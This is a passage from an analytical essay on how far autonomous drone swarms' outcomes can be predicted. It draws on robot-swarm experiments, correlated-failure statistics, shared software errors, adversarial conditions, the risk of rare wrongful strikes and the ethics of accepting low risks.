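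The swarm does not settle exactly on the pattern, because the agents measure imperfectly. If s is the error in comparing two patches, as a multiple of the average density, then in theory, without collisions, the remaining error is (1 / (1 + 1.6/s))² of the pattern's own variance. This is about 6% when s is 0.5, and about 0.35% when s is 0.1. In a finite swarm, however, better sensors eventually stop reducing the error, and only more agents can reduce it further.

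This is good evidence that feedback can make the distribution of agents predictable even when their individual movements are random. It is weaker evidence about weapons, because the smallest simulated swarm was far larger than any coordinated swarm known to have fought, and no enemy was shooting down agents in the most important patches or giving them false readings. Feedback can also overshoot, sending too many drones to fill the same gap.

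### Interchangeable agents

A total may be predictable because it doesn't depend on which agent does what. If 100 identical drones each take a different one of 100 plots, there are about 10¹⁵⁸ possible allocations, and the swarm searches the same area under all of them. The area searched may therefore be predictable even if the drones divide the plots through an auction whose results can't be predicted.

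This does not require a large swarm. Each of the two Ukrainian bombers had a 0.5 chance of dropping the first bomb, but either could hit the trench. The operator can forecast the strike because the drones are substitutes for each other, though two drones are far too few for averaging to help much.

Interchangeability often makes feedback possible, since a swarm can replace a lost drone only if another can do the same job. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) tests this by making robots fail partway through three kinds of task. In each, the remaining robots changed their paths and maintained the main structure the task required. For example, when the task was to form a communication link between a base and a target, the remaining robots changed roles and positions to preserve the link. The results suggest the learned control policy did not depend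 on a fixed set of robots.

Real drones become less interchangeable during a mission as their batteries drain and they use up their weapons. Places and targets may never have been interchangeable. A count of 70 strikes is the same whether one of them hits a tank or an ambulance, even though this matters enormously to the people in the ambulance.

### Why designers add randomness

Designers sometimes make individual agents less predictable on purpose. Identical drones with the same information and the same rule will make the same choice, so if 100 of them head for the nearest unsearched plot, they will arrive at the same one. If each drone instead picks one of 100 plots at random, they would search about 63 plots without exchanging any messages, as in Zhao's example. With 300 drones, they would search about 95. Random choice is wasteful, since a central planner could cover all 100 plots with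 100 drones, but it still works when the enemy has jammed the radios.

Designers can also allow for randomness they add more easily than for an unexpected fault, because they choose the probabilities. The inequalities require the drones' choices to be independent, which they are if each drone draws its own random numbers. But if engineers start every drone's random-number generator from the same value, the drones will all make the same choice.

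Yin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Stochastic Mechanism Underlying Collective Behavior*, list several cases in which noise helps a group. For example, it helps locusts align with one another and helps people coordinate in network experiments. They also filmed wood ants on a narrow wooden road and found that the ants' speeds and turns followed exponential distributions similar to those physicists use for particles in a gas. They then built robots that choose their speeds at random, using similar rules, and gave them no means of communicating with one another.

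In one experiment, the robots moved about in a space while a constant force pressed on its movable walls. The relation between pressure and volume resembled that of an ideal gas. Without following any robot, an observer could forecast how far the walls would move, just as a physicist can forecast the pressure of a gas without following its molecules.

In another experiment, the robots pushed an object towards a light. Robots in the lit area between the object and the light moved fast, while those in the shadow behind it moved slowly, and their collisions drove the object forward. Yin and colleagues report runs with 1,200 robots, including some with an obstacle. Larger groups could move the object further and deliver it sooner, while each robot's computing load stayed the same. The robots send no messages, so an enemy could not disrupt the group by jamming them, but could perhaps misdirect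 it by changing the light.

### A thousand robots that form a shape

In 2014, Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal at Harvard demonstrated feedback and interchangeability with 1,024 physical robots. Each robot, called a Kilobot, is about three centimetres wide and shuffles on vibrating legs. It can exchange infrared messages with robots up to ten centimetres away and estimate their distance but not their direction. A single Kilobot cannot travel far with any precision.

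Every robot received the same program and a picture of the shape to form. A user placed four "seed" robots beside the tightly packed crowd to mark where the shape should begin. Numbers passed from robot to robot, starting at the seeds and rising with each step, so that each robot could estimate its distance from the seeds. Robots on the outside then moved along the crowd's edge to the seeds. To prevent a jam, the program used random choices so that only some of them started at once.

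Each arriving robot calculated its coordinates from its distances to at least three stationary robots that already had theirs. Once inside the shape, it kept following the edge until it was about to leave the shape or was next to a stationary robot with the same number. It then stopped and became a reference point for later arrivals. The shape grew in layers, and it made no difference which robot filled which place.

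The full swarm formed two shapes, each in about twelve hours, and smaller groups completed their shapes in 11 further experiments, all without human help. About 100 robots also formed the same rectangle ten times with similar accuracy, but the arrangement of robots inside it varied considerably. Someone who had watched nine of these trials could have predicted the tenth rectangle well, but not where a particular robot would end up in it.

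The Harvard team had proved that an idealised version of the algorithm would produce the right shape. With a thousand real robots running for hours, rare faults became inevitable, and some could have stopped the whole process. A robot with a stuck motor, for example, might block the robots behind it. The team programmed the robots to detect one another's faults from unexpected changes in distance. A stuck robot could then restart its motors or signal to the others to go around it. Even so, the swarm showed effects that idealised models had not predicted. Traffic jams formed behind slow robots, small errors warped the finished shapes, and robots accidentally knocked others out of the waiting crowd, which left sharp edges that caused more collisions.

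The experiment shows that a large physical swarm can produce a predictable result despite unreliable members. But the robots had a flat table, clear signals and plenty of time, and nobody was trying to stop them. The swarm could recover from random faults in ordinary robots. An enemy would probably target the four seed robots instead, and moving them would mislead every robot that relied on their coordinates.

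### Robots that can move only as a group

*Particle robotics based on statistical mechanics of loosely coupled components* (Li, Batra and colleagues, 2019) describes robots made of disk-shaped "particles" that cling together with magnets. Each particle can only expand and contract, between about 15 and 23 centimetres across, and cannot travel by itself. The particles have no individual identities, so an operator cannot send an order to a specific one.

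Each particle times its expansion according to how much light it receives. Waves of expansion and contraction then pass through the cluster and carry it towards the light. The team tested nine arrangements of nine or ten physical particles, and the clusters moved towards the lamp. The team moved the lamp between tests to rule out a tilted floor as the cause. Groups of up to about two dozen could also carry an object or get around obstacles. When the particles had random timings instead of responding to the light as a common signal, the cluster wandered unpredictably.

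The team tested larger groups only in simulation. For clusters of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 particles, it ran ten random starting arrangements at each of several failure rates. As the clusters grew, the spread in speed shrank, roughly as the averaging argument suggests, but the average speed fell too. With 20% of the particles dead, clusters still moved at 48% to 60% of full speed. Li and colleagues present this as evidence of robustness, which is fair, since one broken part can stop an ordinary robot completely. But a planner who expected a 20% loss of particles to reduce speed by only 20% would have been badly wrong. In simulations with 1,000 particles or more, groups also broke away from the main cluster, which a forecast of the average position could easily miss.

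For a weapon, relying on a common signal would be an obvious weakness. The cluster moves predictably towards the light, so anyone who can move the lamp can control where the cluster goes.

In *A robot made of robots*, Savoie and colleagues (2019) used even fewer machines. They put five "smarticles", small robots that flap two arms and cannot travel alone, inside a loose ring, which moved as they knocked against it and one another. In 50 trials with all five active, the ring drifted, but its final direction in one trial did not help predict its direction in the next. If one smarticle stopped flapping, the ring drifted in a consistent direction relative to that smarticle. The team made the ring drift towards a lamp by programming the smarticles to stop when light hit them. The smarticle nearest the lamp stopped and shaded the others, and when a collision knocked it out of place, another could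 take over its role.

It made little difference which smarticle stopped. Savoie and colleagues measured how evenly the smarticles shared the inactive time, using the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It would be 0 if all the smarticles were inactive for equal time and 1 if a single one accounted for all the inactive time. Over a 25-minute run in which the light changed direction five times, it was 0.21. Over the five individual stretches it ranged from 0.28 to 0.49, so anyone who watched only one stretch might have thought that a particular smarticle controlled the group.

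The team also built a statistical model that treated the collisions as independent. It predicted the average drift well, and correctly predicted that the drift would reverse if the ring was heavy enough. But the real ring's drift varied less than the model predicted, because the collisions were correlated. Correlations can also make the spread larger, so a model may get the average right in every test and still give misleading odds for a single mission.

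An earlier version of the experiment shows how easily the average can change. In *Locomoting robots composed of immobile robots* (Warkentin, Savoie and Goldman, 2018), the ring moved towards the light in 49 of 62 trials. The team then added a small shroud around each light sensor and replaced the hand-held light with a fixed one. After these changes, the ring moved towards the light in only 21 of 64 trials, and usually moved away from it. Both versions were regular enough to be useful, and the team steered the second along a T-shaped path. But nobody could safely have forecast the second set of trials from the first, even though the changes might have looked trivial.

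The U.S. Army's *Shape-shifting robots built from 'smarticles' could navigate Army operations* presents the 2019 work as an Army project that could lead to shape-changing robots. The experiments took place on a level metal plate 60 centimetres square. The ring found its way through a simple maze, but it depended on an experimenter who could see where it was and correct its course with a light.

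## Why shared faults, feedback and opponents can make the total unpredictable

The forecast of 70 successes, with a standard deviation of 4.6, assumes that the drones succeed or fail independently. But fog could blind many of them on the same mission, and a bug in software they all run could ground them together. These are shared causes, meaning single faults, inputs or conditions that affect many agents at once and make their errors coincide. Even a weak shared cause can make a forecast of the total unreliable, and adding more drones does little to help.

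### How correlation limits averaging

Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two drones. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. For simplicity, suppose that it is the same for every pair. Each drone contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the total, and each pair contributes 2ρp(1 − p). There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the variance of the total is Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p). The success rate is the total divided by N, so its variance is this expression divided by N²:

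p(1 − p)[1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ]

As the swarm grows, 1/N shrinks towards zero, but the other term in the brackets approaches ρ. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the success rate is about 15 percentage points for 100 drones and still 14.5 points for 10,000.

| Drones | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if ρ = 0.1 | Effective number of independent drones |
|---|---|---|---|
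| 3 | 26.5 points | 29.0 points | 2.5 |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 15.1 points | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 14.6 points | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 14.5 points | 9.99 |

The effective number is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), the size of an independent swarm whose success rate would vary just as much. If the correlation ρ is 0.1, a hundred drones have an effective number of about nine. Adding more drones can never raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is ten here.

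A correlation of 0.1 between drone failures has a large effect on the total because 100 drones form 4,950 pairs. It is easy to overlook because learning that drone 12 failed raises the chance that drone 37 also failed only from 30% to 37%. Correlations can also be negative, for instance when one drone's failure gives another a second chance to succeed. In a swarm of 100, a correlation of −1/99 between every pair would fix the total exactly.

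The same ρ can describe very different swarms. Suppose that half of all missions take place in fog, and that each drone has a 0.845 chance of success in clear weather and 0.555 in fog. The average is 0.7 and ρ is about 0.1, but the total will usually be near 85 or near 55, and only about 2% of missions will end with between 65 and 75 successes. Suppose instead that a software fault grounds the whole swarm on about 4% of missions, and that each drone otherwise has a 0.73 chance. The average and ρ are the same, but the total is now quite predictable on most missions, at around 73, and zero on the rest.

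Correlation also depends on what the forecaster knows, so a shared cause harms a forecast most when nobody can detect it in time. A planner who knows before launch that there will be fog can forecast about 55 successes with a standard deviation of 5, because the drones in this example are independent once the weather is known.

### Five hundred drones in the same wind

In July 2023, an operator launched 500 identical drones for a light show over a Melbourne harbour, and 427 ended up in the water. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's accident report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), attributes the loss to wind. The manufacturer's wind limit was 8 metres per second. The crew measured 7 on the ground shortly before launch, but the wind reached 18.5 as the drones climbed towards the show area.

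Up to 397 drones at once reported that they were out of position. Some dropped from the upper layers and hit drones below. At least 11 crossed the geofence, a software boundary around the permitted area, so the wind invalidated a bound on the drones' positions as well as the prediction of the total. The pilot ordered the drones to hold their positions, but their motors were too weak for the wind, and most of them sank into the harbour.

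These drones flew scripted routes, so they were not a swarm, but a swarm of the same aircraft would have had the same motors and faced the same wind. The pilot had flown more than thirty earlier shows without incident. Because the drones in each show shared the same weather, those shows were only thirty or so tests of the weather. Counting every drone's flight as separate evidence would have made anyone far too confident.

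### Why identical drones make the same mistakes

Engineers distinguish random errors, such as those from a worn motor, from systematic errors, which are mistakes in the design. Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, apply this distinction to robot swarms and argue that having many robots protects a swarm against random errors. Having many robots protects much less against design mistakes, because every copy contains them. If drone 37's software mistakes a tractor for a tank from a certain angle, drone 12's will probably do so too. If every drone's map omits a new power line, they are all in danger near it. If they all depend on one radio relay, they all lose it at the same time.

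Winfield and Nembrini also wrote that swarms have no common-mode failure point, a single point whose failure disables the whole system, because they have no chain of command. This argument is fair for commanders and hubs but less convincing for identical robots, which run the same code even if they have no leader.

Some of the clearest measurements of shared errors come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched about 13% and 33% of the time. Two models tended to agree more when both were wrong if they came from the same company or were more accurate, and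 the effect of accuracy held even across different makers and architectures.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that, on 568 forecasting questions, the errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If the three models' errors are about equally large, the formula implies that averaging their forecasts is equivalent to using 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent forecasters.

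These results apply only partly to drones. They are good evidence that buying software from different companies does not guarantee independent errors. But they come from text questions, while a drone has to interpret moving images. Kim and colleagues also measured whether models gave the same wrong answer, not how often they were wrong on the same question. Whether drones fail together matters most for the total number of successes. Making the same mistake matters more if they vote on what a target is.

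A typical swarm differs from these tests in two further ways, which have opposite effects on how often its drones err together. The drones may run copies of a single model, which would make almost exactly the same errors on the same image. But they usually see different scenes, or the same scene from different angles, so the copies need not err together. A forecast for a swarm therefore needs a figure from trials with that swarm rather than 0.77.

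### Feedback that settles on an unpredictable value

Feedback can make a total unpredictable even if every drone works perfectly. Suppose one scout drone hovers over each of two valleys. Another 100 drones arrive one at a time, and each picks an earlier drone at random and joins it. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. In the usual version, someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball, and returns it with another of the same colour.

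The share of drones in the northern valley settles because each newcomer changes it less than the one before, but nobody can predict what value it will settle at. The probability of any particular sequence in which k of n drones go north is k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences. Multiplying these gives 1/(n + 1), whatever the value of k. With 100 drones, every split from 0–100 to 100–0 therefore has the same probability, 1 in 101.

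The correlation between any two drones' choices is 1/3, so the share of a million drones that ends up in the north is no more predictable than the share of three independent drones would be. The first arrival alone moves the expected final share in the north from a half to either a third or two thirds. McDiarmid's inequality gives useful limits only when each random input has a small effect, so it helps little here.

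Forecasting becomes much easier once the process is under way. If 80 of the first 100 drones go north, the long-run share going north will be about 79%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. An operator watching the swarm could then forecast the rest of the mission well, but a commander who had to approve it before launch would have to decide without a good forecast.

Stronger feedback can push nearly the whole group to one side. In *The self-organizing exploratory pattern of the argentine ant*, Deneubourg, Aron, Goss and colleagues (1990) studied a colony using a bridge with two equal branches. Ants leave a scent as they walk and prefer paths with more of it. The ants used both branches about equally at first, but eventually most of them took the same one.

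In a simplified model, an ant chooses branch A with probability Aᵃ/(Aᵃ + Bᵃ), where A and B are the amounts of scent on the two branches. If a = 1, this works like the Pólya urn, and a branch with twice as much scent as the other attracts two thirds of the ants. If a = 2, which fits the Argentine ants quite well, that branch attracts four fifths. The extra ants leave still more scent, so a chance early difference in scent can decide which branch the colony uses.

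*Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates* (Jeanson, Dussutour and Fourcassié, 2012) collects similar results for other species, including 15 trials with garden ants on a bridge, 49 with cockroaches choosing between identical shelters and 31 with honeybees attacking one of two identical lures. Across repeated trials, the results form a U-shaped distribution because nearly all the animals often choose the same option and rarely split evenly. The average across trials may still be close to an even split, which is a poor forecast of any single trial.

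Groups are easier to predict when the options differ in a way the forecaster knows about. In *Effect of the land area elevation on the collective choice in ants*, one branch sloped upwards and the other downwards, and colonies preferred the upward branch in about 90% of experiments. But the options may differ in a way nobody thought to check. Jeanson and colleagues describe garden ants that favoured whichever branch had the lighter paper covering, because the covering affected how easily they could detect the scent.

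A swarm of drones that reinforces its own choices may therefore be certain to agree on a valley even when it is uncertain which one. If the two valleys are equally large and empty, this may not matter, because the swarm searches the same amount of ground either way. If only one of them contains a village, the commander needs to know which valley the swarm will choose, and the forecast leaves that out.

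### Half-failed robots that hold back a swarm

Averaging also assumes that a failed agent contributes nothing. Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested this with ten small wheeled robots that moved together towards an infrared beacon. Each robot could detect whether the beacon's light reached it, but not where the beacon was. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and this difference moved the group forward. The method needed at least five working robots.

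A robot that failed completely became an obstacle, and the others went around it. A robot whose motors failed while its signals still worked was much worse, because the others kept treating it as a member of the group and tried to stay near it. Bjerknes and Winfield measured how long the swarm took to get away from failed robots, with ten runs for each case:

| Failure | Average time to leave the failed robots behind |
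|---|---|
| None (time to cover the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One dead robot | 387 seconds |
| Two dead robots | 453 seconds |
| One robot with failed motors | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with failed motors | 1,279 seconds, but the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

They then modelled larger swarms, assuming that a swarm works as long as at least k of its N robots do. If robots fail independently at a constant rate λ, each is still working at time t with probability r = e^(−λt), and the swarm's reliability is

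P(at least k working) = Σ C(N, i) rⁱ(1 − r)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to N

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots from N. They set k at 90% of N, because the swarm of ten always recovered from one half-failed robot but not always from two. A larger swarm is wider and also moves more slowly, so the time it needs to escape a failed robot grows in proportion to N. They estimated it at 87.9 seconds per robot in the swarm.

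If robots run for eight hours on average before failing, a swarm of 20 has a reliability of about 0.9, but a swarm of 40 has only 0.5. The swarm of 40 needs almost an hour to break free. On average, between four and five more robots will fail in that time, and the swarm can tolerate only four. For 100 robots, the formula gives practically no chance of success. If robots last 24 hours on average, the swarm can grow to about 70 robots before its reliability drops to 0.9.

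Although the robots in this model fail independently, one failure slows the whole group, which allows time for more failures. The exact numbers are uncertain because Bjerknes and Winfield extrapolated from ten robots and took the eight-hour figure from a study of other machines. Their model also covers only tasks in which robots must interact to achieve anything. Drones that search separate plots would be much less exposed to this effect. Still, the experiment is a good counterexample to the belief that swarms are robust by default, and it undermines the idea that a larger swarm must be more dependable.

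### When an enemy chooses the surroundings

A forecast made from trials depends on the surroundings in those trials. Suppose each drone has a 0.8 chance of success in easy surroundings and 0.3 in difficult ones, and one trial in five took place in difficult surroundings. The overall chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7, so the expected total for 100 drones is 70 successes. If the difficulty comes from the weather, its past frequency is a reasonable guide, because the swarm's plans don't affect the weather. But an enemy can respond to those plans, and may be able to create difficult surroundings every time. The expected total then falls to 30, although the drones are no worse and the forecasts for easy and difficult surroundings were both correct.

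The planner could sensibly respond by forecasting only what the swarm would achieve in the worst surroundings, but this works only if the planner has identified those surroundings. An enemy with time to study the swarm may well find conditions that its testers missed. The enemy also has a reason to look for whatever the drones have in common, so a correlation measured in friendly trials may be lower than the correlation in war.

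Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, argue that an adaptive opponent could make a team of autonomous aircraft break down abruptly without any component visibly failing. They conclude that designing for noise and faults is not enough. Their paper argues for a research programme and does not report an experiment, so it does not show how often this would happen. The argument is plausible, however, because an opponent can choose the most damaging order of faults, which random faults would follow only by chance.

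If the opponent also has a swarm, each swarm is part of the other's surroundings. Suppose a Red swarm must go to one of two valleys and wants to avoid a Blue swarm that is trying to meet it. If Red prefers one valley, Blue can exploit the preference. In the simplest version of this game, each side does best by choosing at random with equal odds. The swarms will then meet on about half of all missions, but neither side can predict the outcome of a particular mission better than a coin toss. Adding drones would not make the outcome more predictable, because each swarm moves as a whole.

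Real swarms may not settle into such a balance. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list feedback loops, repeating cycles and chaos among the dangers when AI systems adapt to one another. They also point out that developers test today's systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. They are writing about advanced AI in general, but the testing problem is worse for weapons because an enemy will not normally provide its software for trials.

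### What designers can do, and what it costs

One remedy is to run different software on different drones. Suppose the planner divides 100 drones into four groups of 25, each with a different program. If the correlation is still 0.1 within a group but zero between groups, the standard deviation of the success rate falls from 15 points to about 8.5, and the effective number of independent drones rises from 9 to 29. But if the correlation between groups is 0.05, the standard deviation is still about 12 points. The benefit depends on how independently the programs fail.

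John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in 1986, when 27 programmers at two universities each wrote the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They used various models and three programming languages to produce 48 working programs, then ran each on the same million test cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

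Diversity still helped when Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, reducing the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, more than half of the individual failures came from one very bad program, whose effect voting easily eliminated. Nearly a third of the groups still failed, on an average of about 416 cases each, so voting did little against mistakes that most of a group shared.

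Variety can also mean using some worse software. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but voting offered no way to tell which model to trust. An armed force that mixes several programs would also have to maintain and test each one, and test how they interact.

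Independent sensing addresses other shared causes of error. Some drones could carry thermal cameras and others radar, or they could navigate by different methods, so that one condition is less likely to mislead them all. The extra equipment adds cost and weight, and the weight shortens flying time. Designers could also have each drone judge a target before seeing the others' conclusions. This prevents one false report from influencing every later judgement, but it takes longer and loses some of the benefit of sharing information.

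Limiting how much drones influence one another can weaken feedback directly. In the example of the two valleys, the standard deviation of the number of drones in the north is about 29 when all 100 copy an earlier drone. It falls to about 10 if each drone copies only half the time and tosses a coin otherwise, and it would be 5 with no copying. But when one valley really is better, drones that ignore good information will keep going to the wrong one. Requiring several separate reports before the whole swarm changes course also limits influence, but the swarm will react more slowly to a real threat.

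One remedy for half-failed robots is to detect and isolate them. A robot that detected its own motor failure could switch off its signals so that the others would treat it as an obstacle. In Bjerknes and Winfield's experiment, this might have cut the delay caused by a half-failed robot to that caused by a dead one, but they warn that partial failures can be very hard to detect. Another remedy is to repair robots earlier. In the simulations in *Anticipating Degradation*, dealing with faults before they hindered the swarm worked at least as well as waiting for failures in almost all cases. However, early repair temporarily removes robots that still work, and the swarm may find it difficult to manage without them during a one-hour mission.

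## Rare errors and particular victims that a predictable total conceals

A count of successes groups all other outcomes together. A drone that finds no target and a drone that hits a school bus both score 0. A planner who can forecast 70 successes out of 100 may therefore know very little about wrongful strikes (strikes on people or objects that the user did not intend to attack or may not lawfully attack).

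Suppose each of 100 drones has a 0.7 chance of success, a 0.299 chance of failing harmlessly and a 0.001 chance of making a wrongful strike, independently of the others. The chance of at least one wrongful strike in the mission is 9.5%. If the planner learns afterwards that 80 drones succeeded, an unusually good result, this chance falls only to 6.5%. If just 60 succeeded, it rises to 12.5%. These figures assume that successes are counted accurately. If the software records every destroyed vehicle as a success, a wrongful strike that destroys a vehicle will raise the total.

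### Why rare errors are hard to forecast

Ten of these missions involve 1,000 flights and, on average, one wrongful strike. The standard deviation of the number of wrongful strikes is √(1,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 1, as large as the mean. The same flights produce an average of 700 successes, with a standard deviation of 14.5, about 2% of the mean.

If each of 1,000 strikes has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongful, the chance of no wrongful strikes is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, and the chance of at least one is 63%. The chance of exactly one is 37%, of two 18%, and of three or more 8%. One is therefore the best forecast available, but it will be wrong most of the time.

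When errors are rare and independent, the standard deviation as a share of the mean is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of errors. To bring it down to 10%, the expected number must be 100, which takes 100,000 flights if the chance of a wrongful strike is 1 in 1,000 per flight. The planner could then say that there would probably be between 80 and 120 wrongful strikes. The total harm therefore becomes predictable only once there is a lot of it. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, it would take a million flights to reach the same precision. Predictability is a poor measure of safety because the total becomes predictable after fewer flights when the drones are more dangerous.

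The more flights a person is responsible for, the more likely it is that at least one will go wrong. *Getting machines to do your dirty work* (Francis and Karhu, 2023) discusses self-driving cars that each have a 0.01% chance of encountering a certain kind of collision. The programmer of a single car might be tempted to ignore the possibility, but a company that sells 100,000 cars has only a 0.0045% chance that none of them will ever encounter it. Similarly, a commander who launches one swarm has about a 90% chance of seeing no wrongful strike, while a defence ministry that authorises a thousand such missions should expect about a hundred wrongful strikes.

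### Two swarms with the same average

Now suppose the drones never make a wrongful strike on their own, but each mission has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared fault that makes all 100 drones strike wrongfully. Each drone's chance of a wrongful strike per mission is still 1 in 1,000, and the expected number of wrongful strikes over ten missions is still one.

| Over ten missions of 100 drones | Independent errors | Shared fault |
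|---|---|---|
| Expected wrongful strikes | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 1% |
| Average number when there are any | 1.6 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 10 |
| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 10 million | 1% |

The shared fault gives ρ a value of 1 in the correlation formula, so each mission counts as one independent drone, and the total becomes more predictable only slowly as missions accumulate. After 1,000 missions, the swarm with independent errors will have made about 100 wrongful strikes, with a standard deviation of 10. The swarm with the shared fault also has an expected total of 100, but it has a 37% chance of having made none and a 26% chance of having made at least 200.

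The average does not show which swarm is better. A commander who wants to get through ten missions without a wrongful strike would choose the swarm with the shared fault, but a government would choose the other swarm if it feared that a hundred wrongful strikes in one morning could start a war.

Philosophers disagree about whether such differences matter in themselves. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, describes an example from Victor Tadros in which one option will certainly kill exactly one person, while the other has a 50% chance of killing one and a 25% chance of killing two. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but Tadros thinks the difference matters. The opposing principle, which Steuwer describes as "equal treatment for equal statistical loss", would treat the two swarms alike. That principle may have merit for individual deaths, but it is a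 bad guide to the choice between the swarms, because a hundred strikes in an hour can do more than a hundred times the harm of one, for example by overwhelming the only hospital. A planner could give larger disasters extra weight, but would then need the whole distribution and not just its average.

### Where the harm falls

The total also leaves out where wrongful strikes happen. Suppose the search area contains ten villages of equal size. If the risk from independent errors is spread evenly, each village has a 9.5% chance of at least one wrongful strike over ten missions. If all the risk falls on the village beside the main road, the forecast for the swarm is the same, but that village has a 63% chance and the other nine have none.

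The planner could see this difference by mapping the estimated chance of a wrongful strike on each hectare, and could then move the boundary of the search area away from the road. Maps for different times could show that the danger is greatest on market days, when farm vehicles fill the road. The planner cannot predict the exact minute of a strike from these maps, but may not need to in order to choose a safer day.

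The map cannot show whether strikes will happen together. Suppose it gives each of the ten villages a 1% chance of being hit. If the risks are independent, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one village is hit, and almost no chance that all ten are. If the only danger is a single navigation fault that would send drones into every village, there is a 1% chance that all ten are hit and a 99% chance that none is. Both cases produce the same map, so the planner needs probabilities for combinations of places to tell them apart. These might come from simulating many missions and keeping each complete result instead of adding them all into one map.

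A map of places also cannot show who the victims will be, because people move. The planner could add some information about groups, such as ambulance drivers or farmers who work at night, but even a forecast for a group can hide large differences in risk within it. If drones wrongly strike 1 in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles they meet, every vehicle may face the same small risk. Or 999 may face none, while the last is in great danger because it has a long metal pipe on its roof that the software nearly always mistakes for a gun. Better testing might reveal this error before the mission.

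In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (*Ethics and Armed Forces*, 2024), Wood argues for this reason against giving a weapon a single reliability score. Even a rifle's tendency to jam depends on whether a soldier uses it in a forest or a sandy desert, and on how well the soldier maintains it. Wood would ask whether a weapon is reliable for a given task when a given person uses it. The drones' figure of 1 in 1,000 might therefore combine almost no risk over an isolated trench with a much higher risk over a busy road.

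### How much harm a weapon can do before someone stops it

The consequences of a failure depend on the weapon's damage potential, which Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes as the harm a failing weapon can do before a person corrects it. Damage potential grows with the weapon's destructive power, speed of attack, ammunition and range, and with the time people need to notice the failure and intervene.

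He illustrates this with anti-radar weapons that could all use the same targeting software. HARM is a missile that flies for about four and a half minutes, and its operator has to launch it at a known or likely radar. Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. With the same software flaw, Harpy would therefore have many more opportunities to find a wrong target, although it can hit only one. A reusable autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it had fired them all.

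The operators' decisions also differ, because someone firing a HARM can consider whether the target radar stands among houses, while someone launching a Harpy can judge only the likely harm from attacking radars in "this wide area in general".

Scharre says that armed forces must also consider how much damage all the weapons of one type operating at the same time could do together, since a flaw in one is probably present in the rest. He thinks people have an advantage here, because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. This is persuasive for errors of perception, but less so when all the soldiers have the same wrong map.

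A swarm can have a large damage potential even if each drone can strike only once. Suppose a fault makes all 100 drones treat tractors as tanks, and their attacks are spread evenly over an hour. If a supervisor needs five minutes to notice and recall the rest, about eight drones will have struck wrongly. If the drones all attack in the same minute, or the enemy has jammed the supervisor's radio, all 100 could.

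The commander could instead launch ten drones at a time and check the results before sending more. For the swarm with the shared fault, this would reduce the expected number of wrongful strikes over ten missions from 1 to 0.1, if the check always caught the fault. It would do little to prevent independent errors, because a mistake by drone 12 gives no reason to expect one from drone 37. The pauses would also give the enemy time to hide or shoot back.

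Scharre's approach is especially useful when nobody knows how likely a failure is. He argues that complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly will eventually have accidents, at a rate people often cannot predict. An armed force may still be able to work out the most harm a swarm could do before anyone stopped it. A swarm of 100 single-use drones can make at most 100 strikes, even if the estimate of 1 in 1,000 is badly wrong.

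### Can a low risk justify the death of a particular person?

Suppose a commander launches a swarm after careful tests have shown a low risk of wrongful strikes, and one of its drones kills a farmer. Whether or not the law treats that strike as a separate attack, people disagree about what the commander morally owed the farmer. One view is that the low risk, known in advance, can justify the launch and that nothing further needs justifying. The other is that somebody must be able to justify the strike to the farmer in particular.

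*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) makes a strong case for relying on overall risk. It compares autonomous weapons with other engineered products, which must meet a level of reliability, or "tolerance level". If exceptional rain destroys a properly built bridge, perhaps nobody is to blame for the deaths. In some cases, a single failure cannot show whether a product meets the standard. Suppose a malaria drug is acceptable if it makes no more than 1 patient in 1,000 hallucinate. One hallucinating patient does not show that the drug is unacceptable, because the standard applies to the whole group of patients.

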